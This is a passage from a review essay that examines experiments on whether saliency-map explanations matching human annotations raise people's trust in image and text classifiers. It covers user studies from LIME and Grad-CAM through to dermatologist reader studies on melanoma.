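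Some of those sources are visible in the data. Participants rated maps that missed part of the animal lower than maps that extended into the background, although both errors lower the agreement score. They also rated LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones in ways that the agreement scores did not explain. Their ratings were generous overall, with no map rated below 3 even though several had agreement scores under 0.3.

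The benchmark by Mohseni and colleagues is the only one of these that compares agreement scores with ratings from a large group of people. They note that they asked participants how good the explanation was, but not whether they trusted the model. A person may think a map explains a prediction of "cat" well and still have no opinion on how often the classifier is right.

### Sorting cases by overlap and correctness

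An average agreement score mixes correct predictions with wrong ones. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, separate them. Their method calculates intersection over union, recall and precision for each input, and combines these with whether the prediction was correct. This produces eight patterns:

| Overlap between attribution and annotation | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
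|---|---|---|
| Close match | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Attribution covers only part of the annotation | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Attribution covers the annotation and much else | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Little or no overlap | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The "confuser" pattern matters most for trust, because a viewer would see sensible highlights and accept a wrong answer. In one example, the attribution covers a truck with a snow plough, exactly as the annotation does, but the model predicts "pickup" instead of "snowplow". Conversely, a model correctly recognised a snowmobile from the rider's helmet, which was outside the annotated area, and a viewer who expected a close match might have rejected the prediction.

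The study by Boggust and colleagues makes the most direct claim about trust of those covered here. They write that their method helped a dermatologist decide quickly and confidently whether to trust a melanoma-detection model. The evidence is a 30-minute session in which that one dermatologist looked at skin images grouped by pattern. After seeing close matches on malignant lesions, the dermatologist remarked that the model "does a pretty good job". Highlights on the skin around a lesion were not a concern, since cancer cells can spread beyond the visible edge. But the dermatologist concluded "I would discard the model" after many other images showed it relying on unrelated skin or on artefacts in the photograph.

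The session had no comparison group, did not measure trust and involved no diagnoses, so it cannot establish an effect. It suggests that agreement may be more useful for judging a model as a whole than a single prediction. The close matches alone had made a good impression, and the problem became clear only with the other groups of images. A doctor who sees one patient's saliency map at a time would have to notice that pattern without help.

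In a second session, a machine learning researcher used the tool on beer reviews and found several with incomplete or incorrect annotations. The researcher had worked with the dataset before and had never noticed any such problems.

### What an agreement score can establish

If attributions score clearly above a random baseline on many inputs, and close to what a second annotator achieves, that is solid evidence that they tend to highlight the parts of an input that people would mark. The protein study also shows that such evidence can be specific to single heads in a network.

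A low score is harder to interpret. The chest X-ray benchmark paper describes three possible causes: the model relies on the wrong part of the image and the attribution method shows this correctly, the model relies on the right part but the method misrepresents it, or both are at fault. The first should lower a doctor's trust in the model and the second should not, but the score is the same. If the annotations are incomplete, like those that Carton and colleagues found, the score can be low even when the model and method both work well.

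Benchmarks also need an annotation for every input, which is not available in actual use. When a radiologist reads a new patient's scan, nobody has outlined the tumour yet, so there is no overlap to calculate. The radiologist can only judge whether the highlights look sensible, and in Mohseni's study, participants' judgements followed the measured score only loosely.

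## Controlled experiments that vary how sensible the highlights look

To test whether a match with human annotations raises trust, researchers have to change the highlights while keeping the predictions the same. Most of these experiments compare sensible highlights, which fall on the parts a person would mark, with highlights on the background or on random words, and they don't calculate overlap with annotations. Odd-looking highlights lowered trust in several of them. The evidence that sensible highlights raise trust compared with no highlights is weaker, and it depends on the task and the measure of trust.

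### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the attribution method LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To test whether its highlights help people spot a bad model, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

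Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning looked at ten predictions without highlights, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions again.

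| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The loss of trust was warranted, because the classifier was bad. The experiment suggests that highlights in the wrong place lower trust, but it can't show that highlights in the right place raise it, because nobody saw a good classifier with highlights on the animal. There was also no control group that looked at the pictures twice without highlights. Some students may have noticed the snow on a second look, or guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

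In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One relied on features such as email headers and authors' names, which are useless outside the original collection. The other was trained after the researchers had removed many of these features. The flawed classifier was more accurate on test data from the original collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, saw the words highlighted for both classifiers side by side. Judging by which words were more sensible, they were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages, even though it had scored lower on the original test data.

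### Picking the better of two models

Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar comparison with images when they introduced Grad-CAM. They compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet (79.09 against 69.20 mean average precision on PASCAL VOC). They kept only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that people could not identify the better network from its predictions. Fifty-four online workers saw one map from each network and rated which network was more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was +1.27 with the version of Grad-CAM that adds fine detail, and +1.00 with an older gradient-based method.

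The predictions were identical, so the maps must have produced this preference. But in this experiment Selvaraju and colleagues did not measure how well either network's maps matched annotations, and no workers rated the networks without maps. Because the ratings were relative, they also can't show whether the better maps raised trust in VGG-16 or the worse ones lowered trust in AlexNet.

Workers chose correctly because the better network also had the more convincing maps, but a better network may not always have them. In *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019) repeated the design with two versions of a question-answering model, one much better than the other (F1 of 40 against 23). For each answer that both versions gave, 25 students, researchers and IT professionals saw the five facts that had contributed most in each version and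 judged which list explained the answer better. Their votes were converted to a score from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 favours the worse model.

| Attribution method | Votes for the better model | Votes for the worse model | Undecided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 19.5% | 49.5% | 31.0% | 0.386 |
| LIME | 23.5% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 0.476 |
| Deleting one fact at a time | 16.5% | 10.5% | 73.0% | 0.524 |

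With attention weights, people preferred the worse model's explanations by more than two to one. With deletion of one fact at a time, they slightly preferred the better model's explanations, but this method selected the same five facts for both models in 120 of 200 cases, so the explanations often differed little. Participants judged explanations rather than models, and Sydorova and colleagues interpreted their choices as trust.

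Other papers make the same inference. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), 13 people picked the map that best described the object in each of 250 pictures. The improved method scored 109.69 against 56.08 for the original, and the paper concludes that it "invokes greater trust". In *SS-CAM* (2020), ten people chose which of six maps gave more insight into the object, and the paper also reports their choices as trust. Both questions come close to asking which map fits the object best. If the answers count as trust, a better match raises trust by definition, so these experiments can't test whether it does.

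*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked about trust directly. Sixty-five graduate students with computer vision experience saw maps from three differently trained models and rated their agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." This wording has participants base their trust on the map, so the ratings may exaggerate how much the map would matter to someone simply using the model. The students also did not rate any predictions without maps.

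### Highlights on the face or on the background

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. They showed 60 university students a system that appeared to sort photographs into cats and dogs. There was no real classifier. The researchers had chosen the answers in advance and drawn the highlights by hand as translucent red boxes.

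Each student saw one of three versions. Sensible highlights covered telling features such as eyes, ears, snout and paws. Background highlights covered trees or nondescript patches of fur. The third version had no highlights. Within each version, the system was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others, giving six groups of about ten.

To check that the highlights looked as intended, the researchers had fourteen other people rate how well each set distinguished the animal. If fewer than 80% of the ratings for a picture went in the intended direction, the researchers redrew its highlights or dropped them. They did not calculate overlap with annotations, but the sensible boxes mostly covered the face, which is also where Mohseni's annotators tended to mark cats and dogs.

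Each student reviewed 40 photographs and said whether they agreed with the system's answer. The system made two mistakes at 95% accuracy and twelve at 70%, all easy to notice. The students then saw 50 new photographs without answers or highlights and predicted whether the system would get each one right. The share they expected it to get right was an indirect measure of perceived accuracy. At the end, they estimated the system's accuracy directly as a percentage.

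Students who had seen background highlights expected more mistakes. Perceived accuracy on the indirect measure was lower with background highlights than with sensible highlights (p < 0.01) or no highlights (p < 0.001), and the type of highlight accounted for more than a quarter of the variation. The direct estimates were also lower with background highlights than with none (p < 0.05), but did not differ significantly between background and sensible highlights.

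Sensible highlights did not raise perceived accuracy above the level without highlights. It had little room to rise at 95%, but plenty at 70%. The experiment could still have missed a modest gain. With about 20 students for each type of highlight, a simple comparison of two types needs a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Despite its title, the study measured perceived accuracy, not trust. Nourani and colleagues expected the two to be correlated because earlier experiments had found that people's trust depends on the accuracy they observe. But the students did not fill in a trust questionnaire or decide whether to follow the system, and a wrong answer about a cat had no consequences for them.

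The advantage of this design is that the highlights differed only in how sensible they looked. No model produced them, so none was more faithful than another. Nourani and colleagues stress that with a real model, background highlights might be accurate, because the model might rely on the grass. Text models can also rely on features that look unintuitive. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), participants judged such words from a sentiment classifier. Without further help, they could tell whether a word pointed to positive or negative sentiment only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Faithful highlights on these words would look as senseless as a box around a tree, and might reduce users' trust in an accurate model.

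The students were wrong to rate the system lower, since it classified 38 out of 40 photographs correctly whichever highlights they saw, but the students in the husky study were right to do so. Highlights on the background are a good reason to doubt that a model will work on photographs with new backgrounds, but a poor reason to expect more mistakes on the kind of photograph it has just classified well.

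### Model-derived and random highlights

Many experiments use random highlights as a control, because people may respond to highlights of any kind. If random highlights have the same effect as those from an attribution method, the effect can't come from what is highlighted.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) measured reliance in an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, with random highlights as a control. The heatmaps shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, and the random version highlighted ten words chosen at random. Each condition had 80 online workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The classifier was right on 87% of the test reviews, while unaided people were right on 51.1%, close to chance.

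People followed the prediction 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Both rates were significantly higher than when people saw only the predicted label, so even random highlights made people more likely to follow the prediction.

Following the classifier more often was a good strategy here. People were right on 61.9% of the reviews with the label alone and 72.5% with the heatmap added. However, they didn't clearly get better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. With real heatmaps, they followed the correct ones somewhat more, but the difference was not significant. Even when Lai and Tan falsely told them that the classifier was only 50% accurate, they followed it more than they did with the label alone. Almost any added detail seems to have encouraged people who had little idea of the answer to follow the classifier.

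Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found nearly the opposite with offensive tweets. They combined three classifiers with three kinds of display, for nine conditions and 286 valid participants in total. The classifiers were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets, and the last was the best classifier trained on reversed labels. The displays highlighted four words that had influenced the prediction, four random words or nothing.

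The researchers checked that the model-derived words were faithful by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. On the test set it made the same prediction as for the whole tweet in at least 97% of cases, compared with 72% to 77% for random words. Participants labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled the same tweets again with the classifier's help, and finally filled in a trust questionnaire with 19 items. Average self-reported trust was as follows:

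| Classifier accuracy | No highlights | Model-derived highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected self-reported trust more than highlights did. Without highlights, trust was a full point lower for the worst classifier than for the best. Highlights never raised trust, and never lowered it by more than 0.4 points. With the best classifier, both kinds of highlights lowered trust by the same amount, while with the middle one, only random highlights lowered it. People distrusted the classifier that was nearly always wrong, whatever it highlighted.

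Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often participants gave up a correct label to follow a wrong prediction. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 6% of possible cases without highlights, 17% with random highlights and 36% with model-derived ones. The group without highlights was therefore the least likely to be misled, even though it reported the most trust. These percentages come from very few cases, because a classifier this accurate makes about one mistake in 15 tweets. If the nine groups were of equal size, 36% is about eleven people and 6% is about two. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous and say it needs validation.

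### What a random control leaves open

Replacing an attribution with random highlights changes two things at once. The highlights stop reflecting the model, and they usually stop looking sensible. A full experiment would separate faithfulness from sensible appearance:

| | Looks sensible | Looks senseless |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | The insult that made the classifier predict "offensive" | A word such as "problems" that counts as positive for odd statistical reasons |
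| Not faithful to the model | A box drawn by hand on the cat's face | Random words |

Random highlights usually look less sensible than model-derived ones and also represent the model less faithfully. If trust falls when random highlights replace model-derived ones, either difference could be the reason. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for research on whether people also accept explanations that look meaningful but misrepresent the model.

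Viewers can't directly see whether highlights are faithful, so at first they probably react mainly to how the highlights look. But over many cases, faithful highlights can reveal patterns. One of Lai and Tan's participants noticed from a training example that deceptive reviews used "my" and "I" a lot, and applied this to later reviews. Random highlights would not have taught anyone that pattern. Such learning may explain part of the 5.3-point gap between real and random heatmaps, and it has little to do with whether the highlights match what a person would have marked.

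It is unclear what a sensible highlight would be in the hotel-review task. People who can't tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones don't reliably know which words matter, so their annotations would be a poor standard. With tweets, people can recognise an insult, but random highlights can look sensible by chance. If a 15-word tweet contains one insulting word and four words are highlighted at random, the insult is highlighted about 27% of the time. Neither experiment measured how well its real or random highlights agreed with human rationales, so neither can isolate the effect of agreement.

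### Guessing people's ages

A much larger experiment found no clear effect of highlights at all. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 online workers, spread over several conditions, to guess people's ages from photographs. A neural network's guess appeared next to the photograph. Some workers saw only this guess, and others also saw one of three saliency maps:

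- "Strong" maps came from the same network, using integrated gradients, and concentrated on the eyes, the lines of the face, the nose and the mouth.
- "Spurious" maps came from a second network, trained on pictures whose background brightness gave away the age. They often covered both face and background.
- "Random" maps put blobs near the edge of the picture, away from the face, without using any network.

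The predictions always came from the same good network. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance in years between the worker's guess and the network's, so a smaller distance meant more trust. None of the maps changed this distance significantly compared with showing the prediction alone, and the maps did not differ significantly from one another. This was also true when the prediction was inaccurate.

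The result does not rule out a moderate effect. The confidence intervals are consistent with strong maps bringing guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the network's, and with random maps moving them up to 1.48 years further away. Chu and colleagues note that such effects would be sizable, at 30% to 40% of the average distance.

The workers seem to have judged the maps generously. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and reasonable, they gave strong maps 5.37 out of 7, spurious maps 5.05 and random maps 4.71. Some noticed that random maps missed the face, and one wrote that "it did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted the predicted ages because they sounded right. People who have their own impression of someone's age can check a prediction against it and ignore the map.

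Workers may also barely look at the maps, in which case the maps can't help them notice wrong predictions. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on each picture with a strong map, compared with 5.2 seconds with the prediction alone. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) likewise reports that many participants spent little time on the explanations. In one group in that study, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

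### Empty and borrowed explanations

The effect of random heatmaps in Lai and Tan's experiment raises the question of how little an explanation needs to contain. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using an app that recommended meals. Some participants read real explanations, for example that the app needed their details to calculate calories and nutritional values. Others read empty ones, for example that it needed them "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A control group read no explanations.

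| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Followed the recommendation to choose a salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The salad was a mildly bad choice because participants were planning meals for their mother, who dislikes it. Four people in each explanation group chose it anyway, although the empty explanation gave no information about whether the recommendation was good.

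Each group had only ten people, all with an IT background, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. The explanations were also sentences rather than highlights. Still, the study is a strong reason to include an empty explanation as a control. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people trust a system more because of what an explanation contains or just because they were given one.

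*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) used a misleading control rather than an empty one. The system in the study answered yes/no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut an orange on a plate. Its explanations marked the relevant stretches of the video and listed the actions, objects and places it had detected there. In one condition, the researchers replaced these with explanations from other questions. The system gave the same answers in every condition and got 16 of 20 questions right. About 40 online workers took part in each condition, and they saw the correct answer after every question.

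Without explanations, people's answers matched the system's about 80% of the time. True explanations raised this agreement significantly and borrowed ones lowered it. People given borrowed explanations also made more mistakes than people given none, so they weren't simply being more careful about the system's errors.

This is the clearest result in which good explanations raised reliance above the no-explanation level while bad ones lowered it. But the explanations also gave people evidence about the task. A marker at the right moment of the video takes the viewer to the orange, while someone taken to the wrong moment may see no orange and answer "no" without having formed any opinion about the system. People's perception of the system's accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions either, whether they predicted its success on new questions or estimated its accuracy directly.

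That is a surprising contrast with the cat-and-dog study, which used the same two measures. One possible reason is that the borrowed explanations looked less absurd than the background boxes. A video clip of someone washing a carrot is the wrong evidence for a question about an orange, but it is less obviously wrong than a box around a tree. Participants rated the borrowed explanations as less helpful than the true ones, but the statistical evidence for this difference was modest (F = 4.18), whereas the evidence for a difference between sensible and background boxes was strong (F = 35.37).

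### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that had a no-explanation condition. "Good" means sensible, model-derived or true explanations, and "poor" means background, random, empty or borrowed ones.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Good, compared with none | Poor, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (cats and dogs) | Perceived accuracy | No clear difference | Lower |
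| Lai and Tan (hotel reviews) | Reliance | Higher | Higher |
| Papenmeier and colleagues (tweets, 97% accuracy) | Self-reported trust | Lower | Lower |
| Papenmeier and colleagues (tweets, 76% accuracy) | Self-reported trust | No clear difference | Lower |
| Chu and colleagues (ages) | Distance from the prediction | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Eiband and colleagues (meals) | Self-reported trust | Higher, untested | Higher, untested |
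| Nourani, Roy and colleagues (videos) | Reliance | Higher | Lower |
| Nourani, Roy and colleagues (videos) | Perceived accuracy | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Task difficulty explains part of the pattern. Anyone can see whether an animal is a cat, so a box on its face adds nothing to a correct answer, but a box on a tree suggests that something is wrong. In the hotel-review task, people were guessing, and even random highlights gave them something to base their guesses on.

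Whether the task has an objective answer may matter too. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants who adjusted a system's misplaced boxes around objects in images trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only judged whether it was right. Participants who adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic showed no such loss. This evidence is indirect, because the boxes were the system's answers rather than attributions. But it suggests people may forgive an odd choice of words, which is partly a matter of opinion, more easily than a box that plainly misses the object.

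The results also depend on how trust is measured. In the tweet experiment, with the same participants and classifier, highlights lowered reported trust but raised how often people followed a wrong prediction. In the video experiment, explanations changed reliance but not perceived accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found a similar difference between measures without any highlights. A model's stated confidence in its predictions affected how accurate people thought it was, but its stated and observed accuracy generally influenced whether they followed it and how much they said they trusted it more than confidence did. A drop in perceived accuracy, as in the cat-and-dog experiment, therefore doesn't guarantee an equal drop in reliance.

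The conclusion can depend on the comparison group. If the cat-and-dog experiment had included only the two groups with highlights, perceived accuracy on the indirect measure would have been higher with sensible highlights, and researchers might have reported that a match with human judgement raises trust. The group without highlights shows that the whole difference came from the background highlights, which lowered perceived accuracy. The Grad-CAM experiment had no such group, so participants' preference for VGG-16 could have arisen in the same way.

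This difference matters to a company deciding whether to add highlights to a product. Adding them brings a benefit if sensible highlights raise trust. If the only effect is that senseless highlights lower trust, adding them brings a risk that a better match with human annotations can only reduce.

### The average effect of explanations

In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variance in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in the text, where they class anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

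The researchers estimate that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38, so explanations would make almost no difference in some settings and a moderate difference in others.

The average covers every kind of explanation, from interactive dashboards to written accounts, and doesn't specifically measure the relationship between trust and agreement with annotations. The correlation also doesn't establish that explanations cause trust, since people who like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. The average also mixes measures of trust, since 60 of the studies used surveys and questionnaires and 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews.

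More recent work has not settled the question. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments on whether explanations reflect the model correctly. It finds that most research on the subject has measured trust rather than understanding. It also finds that the experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones, but not with partly correct ones. The experiments used image tasks, where people's intuition can make up for a poor explanation.

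The experiments on sensible highlights have the same gap. They compare a box on the face with a box on the background, or influential words with random ones, but the attribution methods in benchmarks usually differ much less. To learn whether raising F1 from 0.5 to 0.6 matters to users, researchers would have to show them the same predictions with highlights at several measured levels of agreement with human annotations, and include a group that sees no highlights.

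## Reader studies with doctors

In a reader study, doctors diagnose a set of cases while researchers vary the help they receive. Unlike the students and online workers in most of the earlier experiments, doctors have trained for years to know where to look, so they can judge whether a highlight makes medical sense. One reader study, on melanoma, also measured how well a model's explanations matched each doctor's own reasons in each case. Trust was slightly higher when the match was closer, but the relationship was very weak.

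### A model trained on dermatologists' reasons

Melanoma is a skin cancer that can look much like a nevus, an ordinary mole. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that tells the two apart in magnified photographs of the skin and explains its predictions in the terms dermatologists use.

Fourteen board-certified dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of lesions that a biopsy had identified. They knew the diagnosis and had to justify it by choosing features from a list and marking where each one appeared. The melanoma features included grey patterns, white lines and thick branched lines, while a typical nevus feature was one pattern in one colour.

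The model predicts which of these features are present and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. Chanda and colleagues also trained it to keep its Grad-CAM maps close to the regions the dermatologists had marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained without the annotations.

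Each explanation consisted of a sentence naming a feature and an outline around the area with the highest Grad-CAM scores for that feature. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion. Clinicians always saw the sentence and outline together, so the study can't separate their effects.

### Three phases

Of the 116 clinicians who completed the study, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were residents and one was a specialist nurse. Each saw 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeat.

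- In phase 1, from July to October 2022, they worked without AI. They gave a diagnosis, chose the features that supported it, marked where those features were and rated their confidence.
- In phase 2, in November, they saw the model's diagnosis and gave their own. They also rated their trust in the model's decision from 1 to 10.
- In phase 3, in December, they saw the model's diagnosis with its explanations and gave the same ratings.

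The lesions and their order were the same in every phase, with at least two weeks between phases. The researchers did not tell participants that the lesions were repeated. Seven participants came from a pilot study and skipped phase 1.

Phase 1 makes the study valuable here because it recorded each clinician's reasons for each lesion before they saw any model output. The researchers could later compare those reasons with the model's explanations.

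### How closely the explanations matched

Chanda and colleagues used the Dice coefficient to measure two kinds of match. The first was between the regions that clinicians had marked and the model's Grad-CAM maps. It averaged 0.48 for the model trained on annotations and 0.39 for the ordinary network, so training on annotations brought the maps closer to what doctors would mark.

The second compared the named features using the Dice coefficient, which is 0.5 if a clinician and the model each list two features and have one in common. The average was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between pairs of clinicians who had looked at the same lesion. The paper describes the model as strongly aligned with clinicians, which is fair because it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But the match was poor in absolute terms. The median was close to zero in both comparisons, so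 in about half of the cases the two lists had practically nothing in common.

The average overlap in features was higher when the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a nevus (0.23).

### Changes in trust and accuracy

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
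| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

The paper's main result on trust is a 17.5% rise from phase 2 to phase 3 (95% confidence interval 13.7% to 21.6%). The last row of the table suggests a much smaller rise of roughly 0.2 points, or 3.5%. That row combines the average ratings that Chanda and colleagues give separately for the model's confident and uncertain predictions.

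The two figures probably differ because the 17.5% is an average of percentage changes on individual images, which gives a lot of weight to low starting scores. Suppose a clinician raises one rating from 2 to 4 and lowers another from 8 to 6. The changes are +100% and −25%, which average to +37.5%, even though the average rating stays at 5. The rise in trust was statistically significant but small on the scale that clinicians used.

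The model's diagnosis alone made clinicians considerably more accurate. Adding explanations raised accuracy by another 0.9 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant improvement (P = 0.34). Explanations also made clinicians follow the model slightly more often, and this 2.4-point increase was statistically significant.

Some of that extra reliance may have been over-reliance. Agreement with wrong predictions rose by 4.8 points (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), but the model made too few errors for the study to distinguish a harmful effect from no effect.

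In phase 3, clinicians trusted the model's uncertain predictions about as much as its confident ones, with average trust of 6.96 and 6.95. The explanations showed whether the model had found "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" for a feature. Chanda and colleagues had calibrated these levels, so predictions without strong evidence should be wrong more often, and clinicians should have trusted them less.

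### Overlap and trust, case by case

Chanda and colleagues expected clinicians to trust the model more when its features overlapped with their own. To test this, they calculated the rank correlation between overlap and trust in the 871 cases where the clinician and the model agreed on the diagnosis. A rank correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether trust tends to be higher in cases with more overlap.

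| Cases | Rank correlation between overlap and trust |
|---|---|
| Both diagnoses, trust with explanations (phase 3) | 0.087 |
| Both diagnoses, trust without explanations (phase 2) | −0.05 |
| Melanoma only, trust with explanations | 0.23 |
| Nevus only, trust with explanations | −0.10 |

The overall correlation of 0.087 is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.15), but its square is less than 0.01, so differences in overlap account for under 1% of the variation in how clinicians ranked on trust. At the upper end of the interval, they would account for about 2%.

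The second row helps test whether the explanations themselves affected trust. An obvious lesion might lead a clinician and the model to list the same features and also make the clinician trust the diagnosis, regardless of the explanation. If so, overlap should also have correlated with trust in phase 2, before clinicians had seen any explanations. It did not, which suggests that clinicians in phase 3 were responding to the content of the explanations. But this test pools both diagnoses, so it is weak for melanomas, where the correlation was strongest.

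For melanomas alone, overlap accounts for about 5% of the variation, which is still small but no longer negligible. The sample sizes for the separate diagnoses are uncertain because the paper gives 567 melanoma cases and 505 nevus cases, which add up to more than the total of 871. Elsewhere it gives 366 melanoma cases, which would match that total.

For nevi, trust was slightly lower when overlap was higher. Chanda and colleagues point to a feature called "melanoma simulator", which one dermatologist had chosen for most of the nevi in the training data. It became the model's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus, and many participants disagreed with it. A model can therefore match its annotations and still differ from other doctors' judgments, because in this case the annotations reflected one dermatologist's habit.

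It explains the low overlap for nevi better than it explains the negative correlation. Clinicians who did choose "melanoma simulator" may themselves have been uneasy about the lesion. They would then have agreed with the model on a reason for doubt, which would give them no reason to trust the diagnosis.

Chanda and colleagues calculated these correlations from the named features. They also measured the overlap between regions, but did not use it in this test of trust. The study therefore tested whether clinicians trust a model that lists the same reasons they do, but not whether they trust one whose attribution map falls in the right place.

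Across phases 2 and 3, clinicians' trust averaged 7.55 when their diagnosis matched the model's and 4.8 when it did not. That gap of 2.75 points is more than ten times the rise that came with explanations. It suggests that when deciding how far to trust a diagnosis, doctors care much more about whether they would have made it than about whether the model's reasons match their own. It doesn't show that agreement causes trust, because a clinician who distrusts a prediction for some other reason will also be more likely to reject it.

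### What the fixed order confounds

Every clinician saw the plain diagnoses first and the explanations afterwards. By phase 3 they had worked with the model once, and most were seeing each lesion for the third time. They may have trusted the model more because it had become familiar, or because they had become surer of their own diagnoses and noticed that the model agreed. They had also just watched a video on how to read the explanations, which may have hinted at what the researchers hoped to find.

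A control group that received plain diagnoses twice would have shown how much trust rises with repetition alone. Alternatively, half of the clinicians could have seen the explanations first. Without either, there is no way to tell how much the explanations contributed to the 0.2-point rise in trust, or to the increases in confidence and in agreement with the model.

The correlation between overlap and trust is the study's best evidence on whether a match raises trust, because it compares cases within a single phase, but it is also the weakest effect in the study.

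### Where dermatologists look

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, using a webcam for some and a more precise wearable device for others. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, first with the model's diagnosis and then with explanations added. The researchers had improved the model, which now reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, and they showed only the explanation for which the model's confidence was highest.

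This time accuracy rose significantly with explanations, from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who wore the dedicated device, the rise from 84.0% to 86.3% was not significant, perhaps because the group was small.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference from the first study, including the better model and the shorter explanations. But participants again saw the explanations only on their second look at the lesions, so part of the gain may have come from the second look itself. The researchers cite evidence that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, which makes it less likely that participants remembered particular lesions. Participants could still have got better at the task or paid closer attention the second time.

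The study did not measure trust. It counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and found more of them when the dermatologist ended up disagreeing with the model:

| | Agreed with the model | Disagreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 fixations | 19.6 fixations |
| Diagnosis with explanations | 16.7 fixations | 22.7 fixations |

Doctors made over a third more fixations when they disagreed with the model, whether or not its prediction came with an explanation. Part of this may be due to harder lesions, which take longer to examine and also cause more disagreement. The result still fits the idea that doctors accept a prediction fairly quickly when it matches their own and start to examine the evidence when it doesn't.

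### Explanations for wrong predictions

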